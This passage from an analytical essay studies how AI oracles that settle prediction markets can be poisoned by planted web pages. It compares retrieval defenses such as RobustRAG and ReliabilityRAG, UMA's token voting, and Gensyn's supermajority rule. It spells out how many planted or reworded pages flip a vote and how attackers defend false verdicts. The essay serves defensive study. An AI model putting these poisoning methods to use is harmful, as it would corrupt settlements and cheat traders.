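An operator can also give the model passages in small groups instead of one at a time. Larger groups give the model more evidence for each answer but leave fewer votes, so each planted passage can affect a larger share of them.

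### How many planted pages a vote can withstand

Suppose ten clean passages split 8 to 2 in favor of the correct answer. Each passage that an attacker replaces can take one vote from the correct side and add one to the other. Two replacements leave at worst 6 to 4, and three leave a tie. In general, a clean majority of a votes to b survives r replacements if

a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b) ÷ 2.

An attacker who plants new pages has slightly less freedom than one who can alter existing pages. The search still returns ten results, so each new page pushes out the lowest-ranked result. If the two pages pushed out had both supported the wrong answer, the vote would still be 8 to 2.

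"Certified" refers to a proof of this kind. For each test question, Xiang and colleagues work out every answer the system could give if an attacker inserted a fixed number of passages, with any content and in any position. If all those answers are correct, the question counts as certified, and certified accuracy is the share of questions that pass. The adaptive attacks that broke many other defenses can't lower this figure, because the proof covers every possible wording. A question that fails lacks a proof, but it isn't necessarily easy to attack.

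The proof requires the clean passages and the correct answer, and the operator of a live oracle has neither. But the operator can apply the same formula to the observed votes. If they split 8 to 2 and at most two pages are planted, the clean vote must have been at least 6 to 4 for the same side. The operator would still need to know that at most two pages are planted, which is difficult.

### Reported accuracy

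The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages. RobustRAG used majority voting for multiple choice and keywords for the other tasks. The certified figures allow for one planted passage.

| Task | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, recent news | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
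| Short answers, general knowledge | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, scored 0 to 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The first row is the closest to an oracle's task. Voting lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and the guarantee covered 69% of the questions. With Mistral 7B, 71% of short answers about recent news were correct without an attack, and 38% were certified.

RobustRAG did much better against real attacks than one might expect from its certified figures. On the same news questions, with false passages planted, Mistral gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time in the ordinary system and 15% of the time with the keyword method. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted, as the formula predicts. The defense took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the ordinary system, rather than ten times, because each prompt was short.

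### Later versions

Reducing an answer to keywords loses information, which is why the biographies got worse. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pages whole. It also answers from each page separately, but then a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives those pages to the main model for a final answer. If two sets are the same size, it uses the one with higher-ranked pages.

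They compared the two defenses on GPT-4o-mini, with hidden instructions in one of ten pages.

| Task | System | No attack | Attack on top page | Attack on tenth page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news | Ordinary | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| | RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| General knowledge | Ordinary | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| | RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
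| | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Biographies, scored 0 to 100 | Ordinary | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG lost accuracy even when there was no attack, and ReliabilityRAG recovered nearly all of it. An oracle would gain less from ReliabilityRAG, because in a Yes or No market all the Yes answers agree with one another and contradict all the No answers, so the largest consistent set is the majority.

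Shen and colleagues also prove that the chance of a planted page getting into the chosen set shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows. The proof assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are planted and that the contradiction checker seldom errs. With two planted pages out of ten, the checker's false-alarm rate on honest pairs must be below about 6%. The checker they used is wrong on about 9% of a standard test, which is a slightly different measure but suggests the condition may not hold. The theorem also applies only when the number of pages is "large enough", so an operator can't use it to calculate the chance for ten pages.

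The two teams disagree about whether a high search ranking is evidence that a page is trustworthy. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine companies have spent more than two decades learning to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can get a page into any position. Shen's assumption seems reasonable for the summit between the United States and China, but Xiang's is safer for the port agreement, which has little coverage.

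Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, object to how much computation it takes to run a model on every passage. Their system forms many small combinations of passages, converts them into embeddings, and looks for a tight cluster containing more than half of them. This works only if most combinations are free of planted passages. Ten passages taken two at a time give 45 combinations. Two planted passages leave 28 clean combinations, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. On one collection with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the system was 71% accurate and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

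The guarantee limits how far planted text can shift the embedding, but it doesn't cover the model's answer. That is weak protection for an oracle, since reports that a deal "was signed" and "was almost signed" may have very similar embeddings.

None of these results comes from a leading 2026 model. Even *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, October 2026) relied mainly on Llama 3 8B. The vote formula holds for any model, but a better model would probably make fewer mistakes on the honest pages, so the correct answer would start with a larger majority.

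### Separate packets for a committee

A planted page reaches all five members of a committee if they share an evidence packet, but only one if each has a separate packet with no pages in common. With separate packets, a false verdict under a 4-of-5 threshold takes at least four planted pages, each in a different packet and each believed, unless a member errs for some other reason. Splitting the evidence addresses the shared failures that limited the committees in the transfer experiments, and it would work even with five copies of the same model.

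Dealing the pages out at random makes the attack even harder. If the operator collects 50 pages and gives each member ten, four planted pages will reach four different members only 22% of the time. With eight planted pages, the chance of reaching at least four members rises to about 90%, but the attacker has to get all eight into the search results. Each planted page also has to convince a member that is reading mostly honest pages.

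The drawback is that honest evidence is spread just as thinly. If only two local newspapers reported the port agreement, at most two members would see a report, and the committee could reach four correct votes only if other members guessed. Suppose members treat the lack of a report as a No, as Kota's models tended to. If both reports went to the same member, the other four would vote No and the committee would issue a wrong verdict without any attack. With ten pages dealt two to a member, that would happen one time in nine. Members with separate packets therefore need the option to abstain.

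A compromise is to give each page to more than one member. If t members read each page, an attacker needs at least k ÷ t planted pages, rounded up, to get k false votes. For a 4-of-5 committee, the options are:

| Members who read each page | Planted pages needed for a false verdict | Planted pages needed to block a verdict | Members that two honest reports can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
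| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

If each page goes to two members, the committee can reach a correct verdict on the port agreement, but a single planted page could then block that verdict. An operator might give members separate sets of pages for well-covered events and overlapping sets for obscure ones, with human judges ready to take over.

The members must also vote before they communicate. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes MADAM-RAG, a system that gives each document to its own agent and then has the agents debate. As *Architecture Matters* (2026) points out, one planted document among ten reaches exactly one of the ten agents. But in later rounds every agent reads a summary of the earlier answers, which may repeat the planted claim, so the limit of one spoiled vote per document applies only to the first round.

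### When separate pages share a source

The formula counts pages, but an attacker may be able to change several honest pages at once. Suppose six of the eight pages supporting the correct answer are rewrites of one news agency report. If someone deceives the agency, all six will support the wrong answer, and the vote will go from 8 to 2 for the correct answer to 8 to 2 against it. The formula should therefore count how many separate origins the attacker can corrupt.

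The obvious remedy is to find pages that depend on one another and count them as one vote. Deleting them would be riskier. *GuardRAG* (2026), which describes a defense that removes suspicious clusters of similar documents, acknowledges that honest documents in close agreement can look like a coordinated attack. Counting a cluster once keeps its information but leaves fewer votes.

An attacker who owns several sites will try to make them look unrelated. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, generated groups of six passages that supported the same wrong answer in different words. A filter that compared wording caught every group of identical copies and none of the reworded groups. A filter based on embeddings caught 86% of the reworded groups while wrongly flagging 1.8% of honest pairs on the same topic. A stricter setting raised these rates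 to 99% and 12%.

Rewording the planted passages also made them more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model ten passages, of which six were planted, two contained the correct answer and two were filler. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were identical and 22.8% when they were reworded.

This experiment also reveals a weakness in splitting the evidence. The five models tested gave the attacker's answer 16% to 22% of the time when they read all ten passages together. The scoring was strict and may have missed some of the attacker's successes, but many of the other answers were refusals. If the models had instead read each passage separately and believed it, the attacker would have won every vote by six to two. A reader who sees all the evidence can notice a conflict and decline to answer, which isolated readers can't do.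 An operator could add a non-voting reader who sees every packet and can escalate the question to human judges. An attacker could exploit that reader to cause delays, but not to force a payment.

Members who run their own searches may not have separate evidence either, because the same planted page may appear in everyone's results, perhaps even on different search engines. The operator should collect the results centrally, remove duplicates and divide the remaining pages among the members. Comparing web addresses won't catch every duplicate, because the same article can appear at several addresses.

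### Pages with nothing relevant to say

Many search results don't answer the question. If seven of ten passages contain nothing useful, two support the correct answer and one is planted, the vote is only 2 to 1. Replacing one of the two correct passages with a planted one would reverse it. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method based only on the retrieved passages can work unless the useful honest ones outnumber the planted ones.

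Their keyword method has a further weakness when few passages are useful. In their settings for short answers, a keyword survives if it appears in at least

min(0.2 × n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. If n is five or less, a keyword needs to appear only once, so the keywords from a single planted passage reach the final prompt. The model might still choose the right answer, but the count no longer protects it.

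This may help explain why a later test was less favorable. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports that two attacks, each using one planted document, succeeded 43% and 48% of the time on general-knowledge questions against a defense modeled on RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues had measured success rates of at most 12% on questions from the same collection. The later test used newer attacks, so the threshold may be only part of the reason.

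Dropping the "I don't know" replies is especially dangerous for an oracle when nothing has happened, because a single planted report of a signing ceremony could then win by one vote to none. An operator can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of passages that answer the question, such as five, and sending the question to human judges if there are fewer. Under that rule, the judges would nearly always have to decide the port agreement question.

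### Facts spread across several documents

Some questions can't be answered from any single page. One report might say that two ministers will sign a trade deal at the end of a summit, and another that the summit closed on 30 May with every planned document signed. A reader needs both reports to conclude that the deal exists.

Dahal and Xiong measured this problem with a version of RobustRAG's keyword method. They retrieved five passages for each question, one of them planted. On 100 questions that required combining facts, the defense removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others. On 100 simpler questions, it reduced the number of responses containing that answer from 64 to 42. Some responses mentioned the false answer only to reject it. When a model instead counted only responses that endorsed the false answer, the defense's total on the simpler questions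 was 20 rather than 42.

The new errors probably arose because an honest passage with half the facts couldn't answer the question, while the planted passage could. The small number of passages may also have contributed, since the original keyword threshold would be useless with five or fewer answers.

A rival defense, TrustRAG, did better in the same test, cutting responses that endorsed the attacker's answer from 35 to 11 on the harder questions and from 42 to 7 on the simpler ones. But TrustRAG relies partly on what the model learned in training, and Tan and colleagues note that such defenses work less well when the model knows little about the subject, as is usual with recent news.

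Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking a complex question into simpler ones and voting on each. The operator could ask whether the ministers planned to sign at the summit, and then whether every planned document was signed. If a Yes verdict requires both answers to be Yes, an attacker can get a false No by reversing just one of the votes, and a false Yes by reversing every vote that is correctly No, which may also be just one. Several pages confirming one fact don't protect the vote on another fact that only one newspaper reported.

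## Human votes as a check on the AI's answer

Several of the designs described so far escalate a question to human judges when the models disagree or the evidence is weak. On Polymarket, those judges are holders of UMA's token, who have voted on more than 3,000 disputed questions. Their record gives some idea of how well people would correct an AI oracle that had accepted a planted page. It also shows that human judges may have a financial stake in the answer.

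### How a dispute reaches the voters

Whoever proposes an answer posts a bond, typically $750, and anyone who disagrees has two hours to post a matching bond. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, the first dispute only starts a second round of proposals. If somebody disputes the second proposal, the question goes to the token holders, who debate it on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours. The winner of the dispute gets their bond back plus half of the loser's.

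A challenger with no bet on the question therefore risks $750 to gain $375, which is worthwhile only if he is more than two-thirds sure of winning. Traders who stand to lose their bets have a stronger motive to challenge. But in a market with few traders, there may be nobody watching during the two hours after an AI oracle proposes a false answer. A Polymarket spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that only 0.2% of the platform's contracts lead to a vote.

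UMA has also restricted who may propose resolutions. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) reports that an August 2025 update limited proposals to 37 approved addresses. Anyone can still dispute a proposal, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to everyone.

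Holders must lock up, or stake, their tokens to vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the stake. Voters submit encrypted votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24, so nobody can see how the others voted before deciding. UMA's *DVM 2.0* requires at least 5 million tokens to vote and 65% of all staked tokens to back the same answer. If a vote fails either test, it moves to the next round, and after four failures it can be deleted. An attacker therefore needs 65% of the stake to force a result but only a little over 35% to prevent one.

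A voter who misses a vote or backs the losing answer loses 0.1% of their stake to those who backed the winning one. UMA's theory is that people who can't coordinate will choose the answer they expect others to choose, and that this will usually be the true one. But voters talk to each other beforehand, and they may know how the largest holders are leaning.

### The minerals deal and the suit

In March 2025, the voters upheld a Yes answer in the market on the Ukrainian minerals deal before any qualifying agreement existed. The market's implied probability of Yes jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, according to CoinDesk (2025), and many users suspected a large UMA holder of manipulating the vote.

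Reports differ on how many tokens that holder used. Cryptonewz (2025) names the account BornTooLate.eth, which had about 1.3 million tokens and was one of the five largest stakers. ForkLog repeats a claim that one holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, or 25% of the votes. Gensyn says the same person controlled more than 25% of all UMA tokens, which would be a much larger holding, since many tokens are never used to vote.

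A holder with 25% of the votes could not have decided the result alone. If the holder's 5 million tokens were a quarter of the total, people voted with about 20 million. Yes needed at least 13 million of those to win under the 65% rule, so at least 8 million must have come from other voters. Those voters may have believed the answer, or they may have followed the big holder to avoid the penalty for being in the minority.

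The motive is unclear too. Boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* notes that none of the participants seems to have made a large profit. UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that Polymarket acknowledged the market had resolved against its users' expectations but refused refunds. The case is good evidence that a vote can confirm a premature answer, but weaker evidence that someone planned the outcome for gain.

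The dispute over whether President Zelensky wore a suit was about the meaning of the word "suit". a16z crypto points out that the BBC and the New York Post called his outfit at a NATO summit a suit. Traders proposed and disputed both answers, and the token holders settled on No. Gensyn reports the argument that a similar outfit had earlier been ruled not a suit. Losing traders alleged manipulation, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected.

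Reading the evidence more carefully would not have settled that question, because everyone had seen the photographs. Similar disputes keep arising. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). In such markets, a dishonest voter can vote for the side he has bet on and defend his vote as a reasonable reading of the rules.

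### Voters with bets of their own

UMA's rules allow people to vote on bets in which they have a stake. The Wall Street Journal compared Polymarket accounts with blockchain records and found that it could link at least 60% of active UMA voters over the past year directly to a Polymarket account. In nearly one in five disputes (more than 300), at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

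These figures show conflicts of interest, but not that the conflicts changed any results. "At least one voter" might be someone with a few tokens and a $20 bet. The article doesn't report how often the conflicted votes were decisive, or whether those voters voted for the outcomes they had bet on.

Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal through its spokesman, James Fry, that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. It said the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. That is probably true of some complaints. One losing trader in the article had bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. The voters decided, with 87% of the tokens, that a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government covered Hezbollah. The trader disagreed, but a majority that large is hard to attribute to one or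 two big holders.

The Journal also spoke to a voter known as Scout, a former committee member of UMA.rocks, a service that pools holders' tokens and cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes. The service dismissed him in April 2026 over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies. He admitted that he regularly bet on disputed contracts while voting on them. He argued that voters without a bet spend at most five minutes on a question, while people with money at stake do the research.

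He has a point about effort, since someone with money at stake might well be the first to notice that a newspaper cited as evidence did not exist a month ago. But a voter who profits from the false answer has a reason to keep quiet about it. Traditional finance has a similar problem. Committees of large market participants decide when a borrower has defaulted, which determines whether credit default swaps, a kind of insurance on debt, pay out. a16z crypto notes that critics accuse these committees of secrecy and conflicts of interest too.

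Traders had disputed more than 1,150 Polymarket bets in 2026 by the time of the Journal's article, more than in all of 2025. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported in July on a lawsuit alleging that the settlement process is open to manipulation. Polymarket is also planning its own token, which might replace UMA's in settling disputes, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure launches USDC backed Polymarket USD token*. A new token would not by itself stop its holders from betting on the questions they decide.

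### Making a dishonest vote expensive

UMA has traditionally relied on the idea that a successful attack would make its token worthless, so the attacker would lose more than he gained. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* concedes that this is "probably not entirely true", since an attacker could sell his tokens for something afterwards. UMA makes that harder by requiring stakers to wait seven days before withdrawing.

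The direct penalty for a wrong vote is small, about $1,000 for someone with $1 million staked. If the attack succeeds, the attacker doesn't pay even that, because UMA treats the winning answer as correct. The honest minority pays the penalty instead, and the attacker receives a share of it.

Liu and colleagues measured how often UMA's voters had enough at stake to deter an attack. For each of 3,029 disputed markets, they used open interest, the total value of active positions, to estimate what a false result could be worth. In 24 markets, fewer than 1%, that sum exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. Open interest probably overstates the gain, because one attacker can seldom buy every losing position. However, the dollar value of the staked tokens has fallen since 2025, and at some dates it would have been too low to secure a single $5 million market.

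Their remedy is to require enough stake for each market before a vote can settle it:

required stake = possible gain ÷ share of the vote needed to control the result.

If a false result could earn an attacker $1.3 million and controlling the outcome takes 65% of the vote, the market needs $2 million of committed stake. The attacker would then have to risk at least $1.3 million of their own tokens.

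The calculation is harder when the same tokens secure several markets at once. Suppose one voter supplies the whole $1 million stake behind three markets, each worth $400,000 to an attacker. Corrupting one market would put $650,000 of his stake at risk for a gain of $400,000. Corrupting all three would bring in $1.2 million, but he can't lose more than $1 million. The protocol therefore adds up each voter's share of the required stake across all the markets and postpones some markets if the total exceeds what the voter has.

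The penalty no longer depends on which side wins. Voters' stake stays locked for a time after the vote, and anyone can post a bond to appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, the dishonest voters lose the stake behind it, which goes towards compensating the people they harmed. The original payout stands, so users get their money quickly, but a wrong result is never reversed. Paying honest people to vote would cost little. In simulations where checking a question cost a voter $4 on average, rewards of about $480 or less were enough for 99% of the markets that had sufficient stake, and a single forfeited $750 bond would cover that amount.

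The security proof assumes that every voter who checks the facts learns the correct answer, and that the reviewer is always right. A planted page breaks the first assumption. Voters who believe the page have no dishonest motive. The threat of losing their stake only makes them more careful, and they might lose it for an honest mistake. In the cheapest simulated scenario, at 20 cents a question, voters check the facts with an AI's help. If they use models similar to the oracle's, the page that fooled the oracle might fool them too. Liu and colleagues also exclude ambiguous markets such as the one about the suit, because a vote can't be punished as wrong when there is no correct answer.

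### How closely models match the human results

If models reached the same answers as UMA's process, an operator could use them to spot suspicious votes. Wen and colleagues gave their models only information available before the final decision, and the best one agreed with the recorded result in about 90% of disputed markets. Alibaba's Qwen Max nearly matched it, at 89.19%, and gave the same answer in all three runs on 96.14% of the questions. A version of GPT-4o built for web search agreed least often, at 71.43%.

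High agreement doesn't mean the models can replace the voters in hard cases. The sample includes every market with at least one dispute and a final resolution, and some of those never reached a vote because nobody disputed the second proposal. Many disputes are about answers proposed too early, and these disputes are easy to settle a few days later. Consistent answers across runs are not much reassurance either, since a model misled by a planted page may give the same wrong answer every time.

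Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from a market's rules whether someone would later dispute it. Half of the 1,098 test cases were disputed, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best model reached 57% and GPT-4o only 40%. An operator who wants to reserve human judges for the markets that will need them probably can't identify those markets from their rules.

### Gensyn's supermajority rule

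In Gensyn's 2026 proposal, an AI model answers first, and token holders can overturn its answer only if a supermajority α votes to do so. If the model is usually right, a high α protects its answers from being overturned by large holders.

Let ε be the model's error rate, the chance that its report is wrong. Suppose an attacker controls a share q of the votes and everyone else votes for the truth. If the report is correct, the attacker has to overturn it, which takes a share of at least α. If the report is already wrong, he only has to defend it. The honest voters have a share of 1 − q and need α to correct the report, so he succeeds if

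q > 1 − α.

Gensyn scores each attack by how easy it is, meaning the share of the vote that the attacker can do without, multiplied by the chance that the opportunity arises. Overturning a correct report scores (1 − ε)(1 − α), and defending a wrong one scores εα. The system's vulnerability is the larger of the two:

vulnerability = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}.

Raising α lowers the first score and raises the second, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal. Setting (1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα and multiplying out gives 1 − ε − α + εα = εα, and therefore

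α = 1 − ε.

Putting this back into either score gives a vulnerability of ε(1 − ε).

For a model that errs 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. With a simple majority, the vulnerability would be 0.475, ten times as high. These scores are useful for comparing rules, but they are not the probability that an attack succeeds.

The result depends on a condition that Gensyn calls credible neutrality: given the true answer and the state of the world, the report must not depend on who has bet what. A model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt roughly meets this condition, but a human proposer who has seen the bets does not. Without neutrality, an attacker could shape the report as they liked, and no threshold would bring the worst-case vulnerability below 0.5.

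Gensyn compares its rule with a simple majority at UMA, but according to UMA's documentation, an answer needs 65% of the stake to win. If a vote falls short at UMA, no answer wins until enough voters agree, whereas under Gensyn's rule the AI's answer stands.

### The same rule with a planted page

Suppose an attacker plants a false report of a signing ceremony and the model accepts it. At α = 95%, he can keep the wrong verdict in place with just over 5% of the votes, compared with about half under a simple majority. If 20 million tokens vote, as apparently happened on the minerals deal, he needs a little over 1 million. BornTooLate.eth's reported 1.3 million would have been enough, as would the 8% of votes that UMA.rocks casts.

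The attacker may not need any tokens. Gensyn assumes that all the other voters recognize the truth, but if the page convinces more than one honest voter in 20, the false answer stands. Careless voters and those with their own bets on the false answer would also help him. The 87% majority in the Hezbollah vote would have fallen short of the 95% needed to overturn the AI's answer.

The neutrality condition holds throughout this attack because it takes the state of the world as given, including everything published on the web. The model read the planted page and answered as it would have with the same page online and no bet placed. The attacker's bet influenced the model only by giving him a reason to write the page.

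The weak step in Gensyn's argument is setting the threshold as though an attacker couldn't change the error rate ε, even though Gensyn defines ε for a given state of the world. The table applies Gensyn's formula to higher error rates.

| Chance that the AI's report is wrong | Vulnerability at 50% | Vulnerability at 65% | Vulnerability at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.475 | 0.333 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.400 | 0.280 | 0.190 |
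| 35% | 0.325 | 0.228 | 0.333 |
| 60% | 0.300 | 0.390 | 0.570 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.950 |

The 95% rule is worse than a simple majority once a planted page fools the model more than about 34% of the time. An operator could therefore use a high threshold for well-covered events and a lower one for obscure questions. The lower threshold would make it easier for large holders to overturn correct answers to obscure questions, but those markets usually hold less money.

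Gensyn also suggests basing the threshold on the model's confidence. Overturning an answer given with 80% confidence would take 80% of the votes, and overturning one given with 99% confidence would take 99%. This works when the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But if a planted page makes the model 99% confident in a false answer, the attacker needs only a little over 1% of the votes to defend it.

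If a question has several possible answers and the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the threshold can be higher still, because an attacker who has bet on one wrong answer in advance seldom benefits. With a 5% error rate spread over three wrong answers, the optimal threshold is about 98%. A planted page removes this advantage by steering the model towards the attacker's chosen answer.

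Gensyn acknowledges that sources can be corrupted. It cites the suspicious temperature reading in Paris, lists resistance to bad data as a separate requirement, and leaves a full discussion of it to a later post. Its result therefore defends against people who buy votes, which is useful when the model's evidence is sound. Gensyn also mentions a series of appeals, in which traders could pay for a more expensive model, or perhaps a panel of models, before resorting to a token vote. A panel reading different sources might catch a planted page, but Gensyn has not worked out the details.

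### Fixing the model in advance

a16z crypto proposes recording the exact model version and prompt on the blockchain when a contract is created. Traders could see which model will judge the bet, what it will be asked and which sources it may use, and stay away if they object. When the time comes, the system runs that model with that prompt.

This commitment prevents an operator from switching to a more favorable model after seeing the bets, or rewording the prompt because a large customer complained. Gensyn also expects it to make a model approximately neutral. The commitment is easier to verify with an open-weight model, because anyone can check that the weights match the record. With a closed model, traders would have to trust the developer to run the promised version and keep it available until the contract ends.

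The same openness lets an attacker rehearse on a copy of the system, and a six-month contract gives him six months to find a page that fools the model. If researchers publish a new injection that works against the chosen model during that time, the operator must either leave the weakness in place or break the commitment that traders relied on.

a16z crypto argues that a model doesn't have to be perfect as long as it is predictable, because traders can take its habits into account. That is reasonable for honest mistakes. If a model tends to read "agreement" strictly, the price of Yes will fall a little and nobody is cheated. But traders can't allow for a page that an attacker is keeping back until the last day. Predictability helps him more than it helps them, since he knows both how the model behaves and what it is going to read.

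An operator could keep most of the benefit by committing to a procedure instead of a single model. The contract might list ten combinations of model and prompt and state that a public random draw will choose one after the system has saved its evidence. Nobody could control the draw, and an attacker would need a page that worked on most of the combinations. Attacks that beat a resistant model often work on weaker ones, so this would help much only if every model on the list were resistant. The contract could also allow security updates under rules published in advance, such as a week's notice and an outside auditor's approval, though each exception would give traders something else to dispute.
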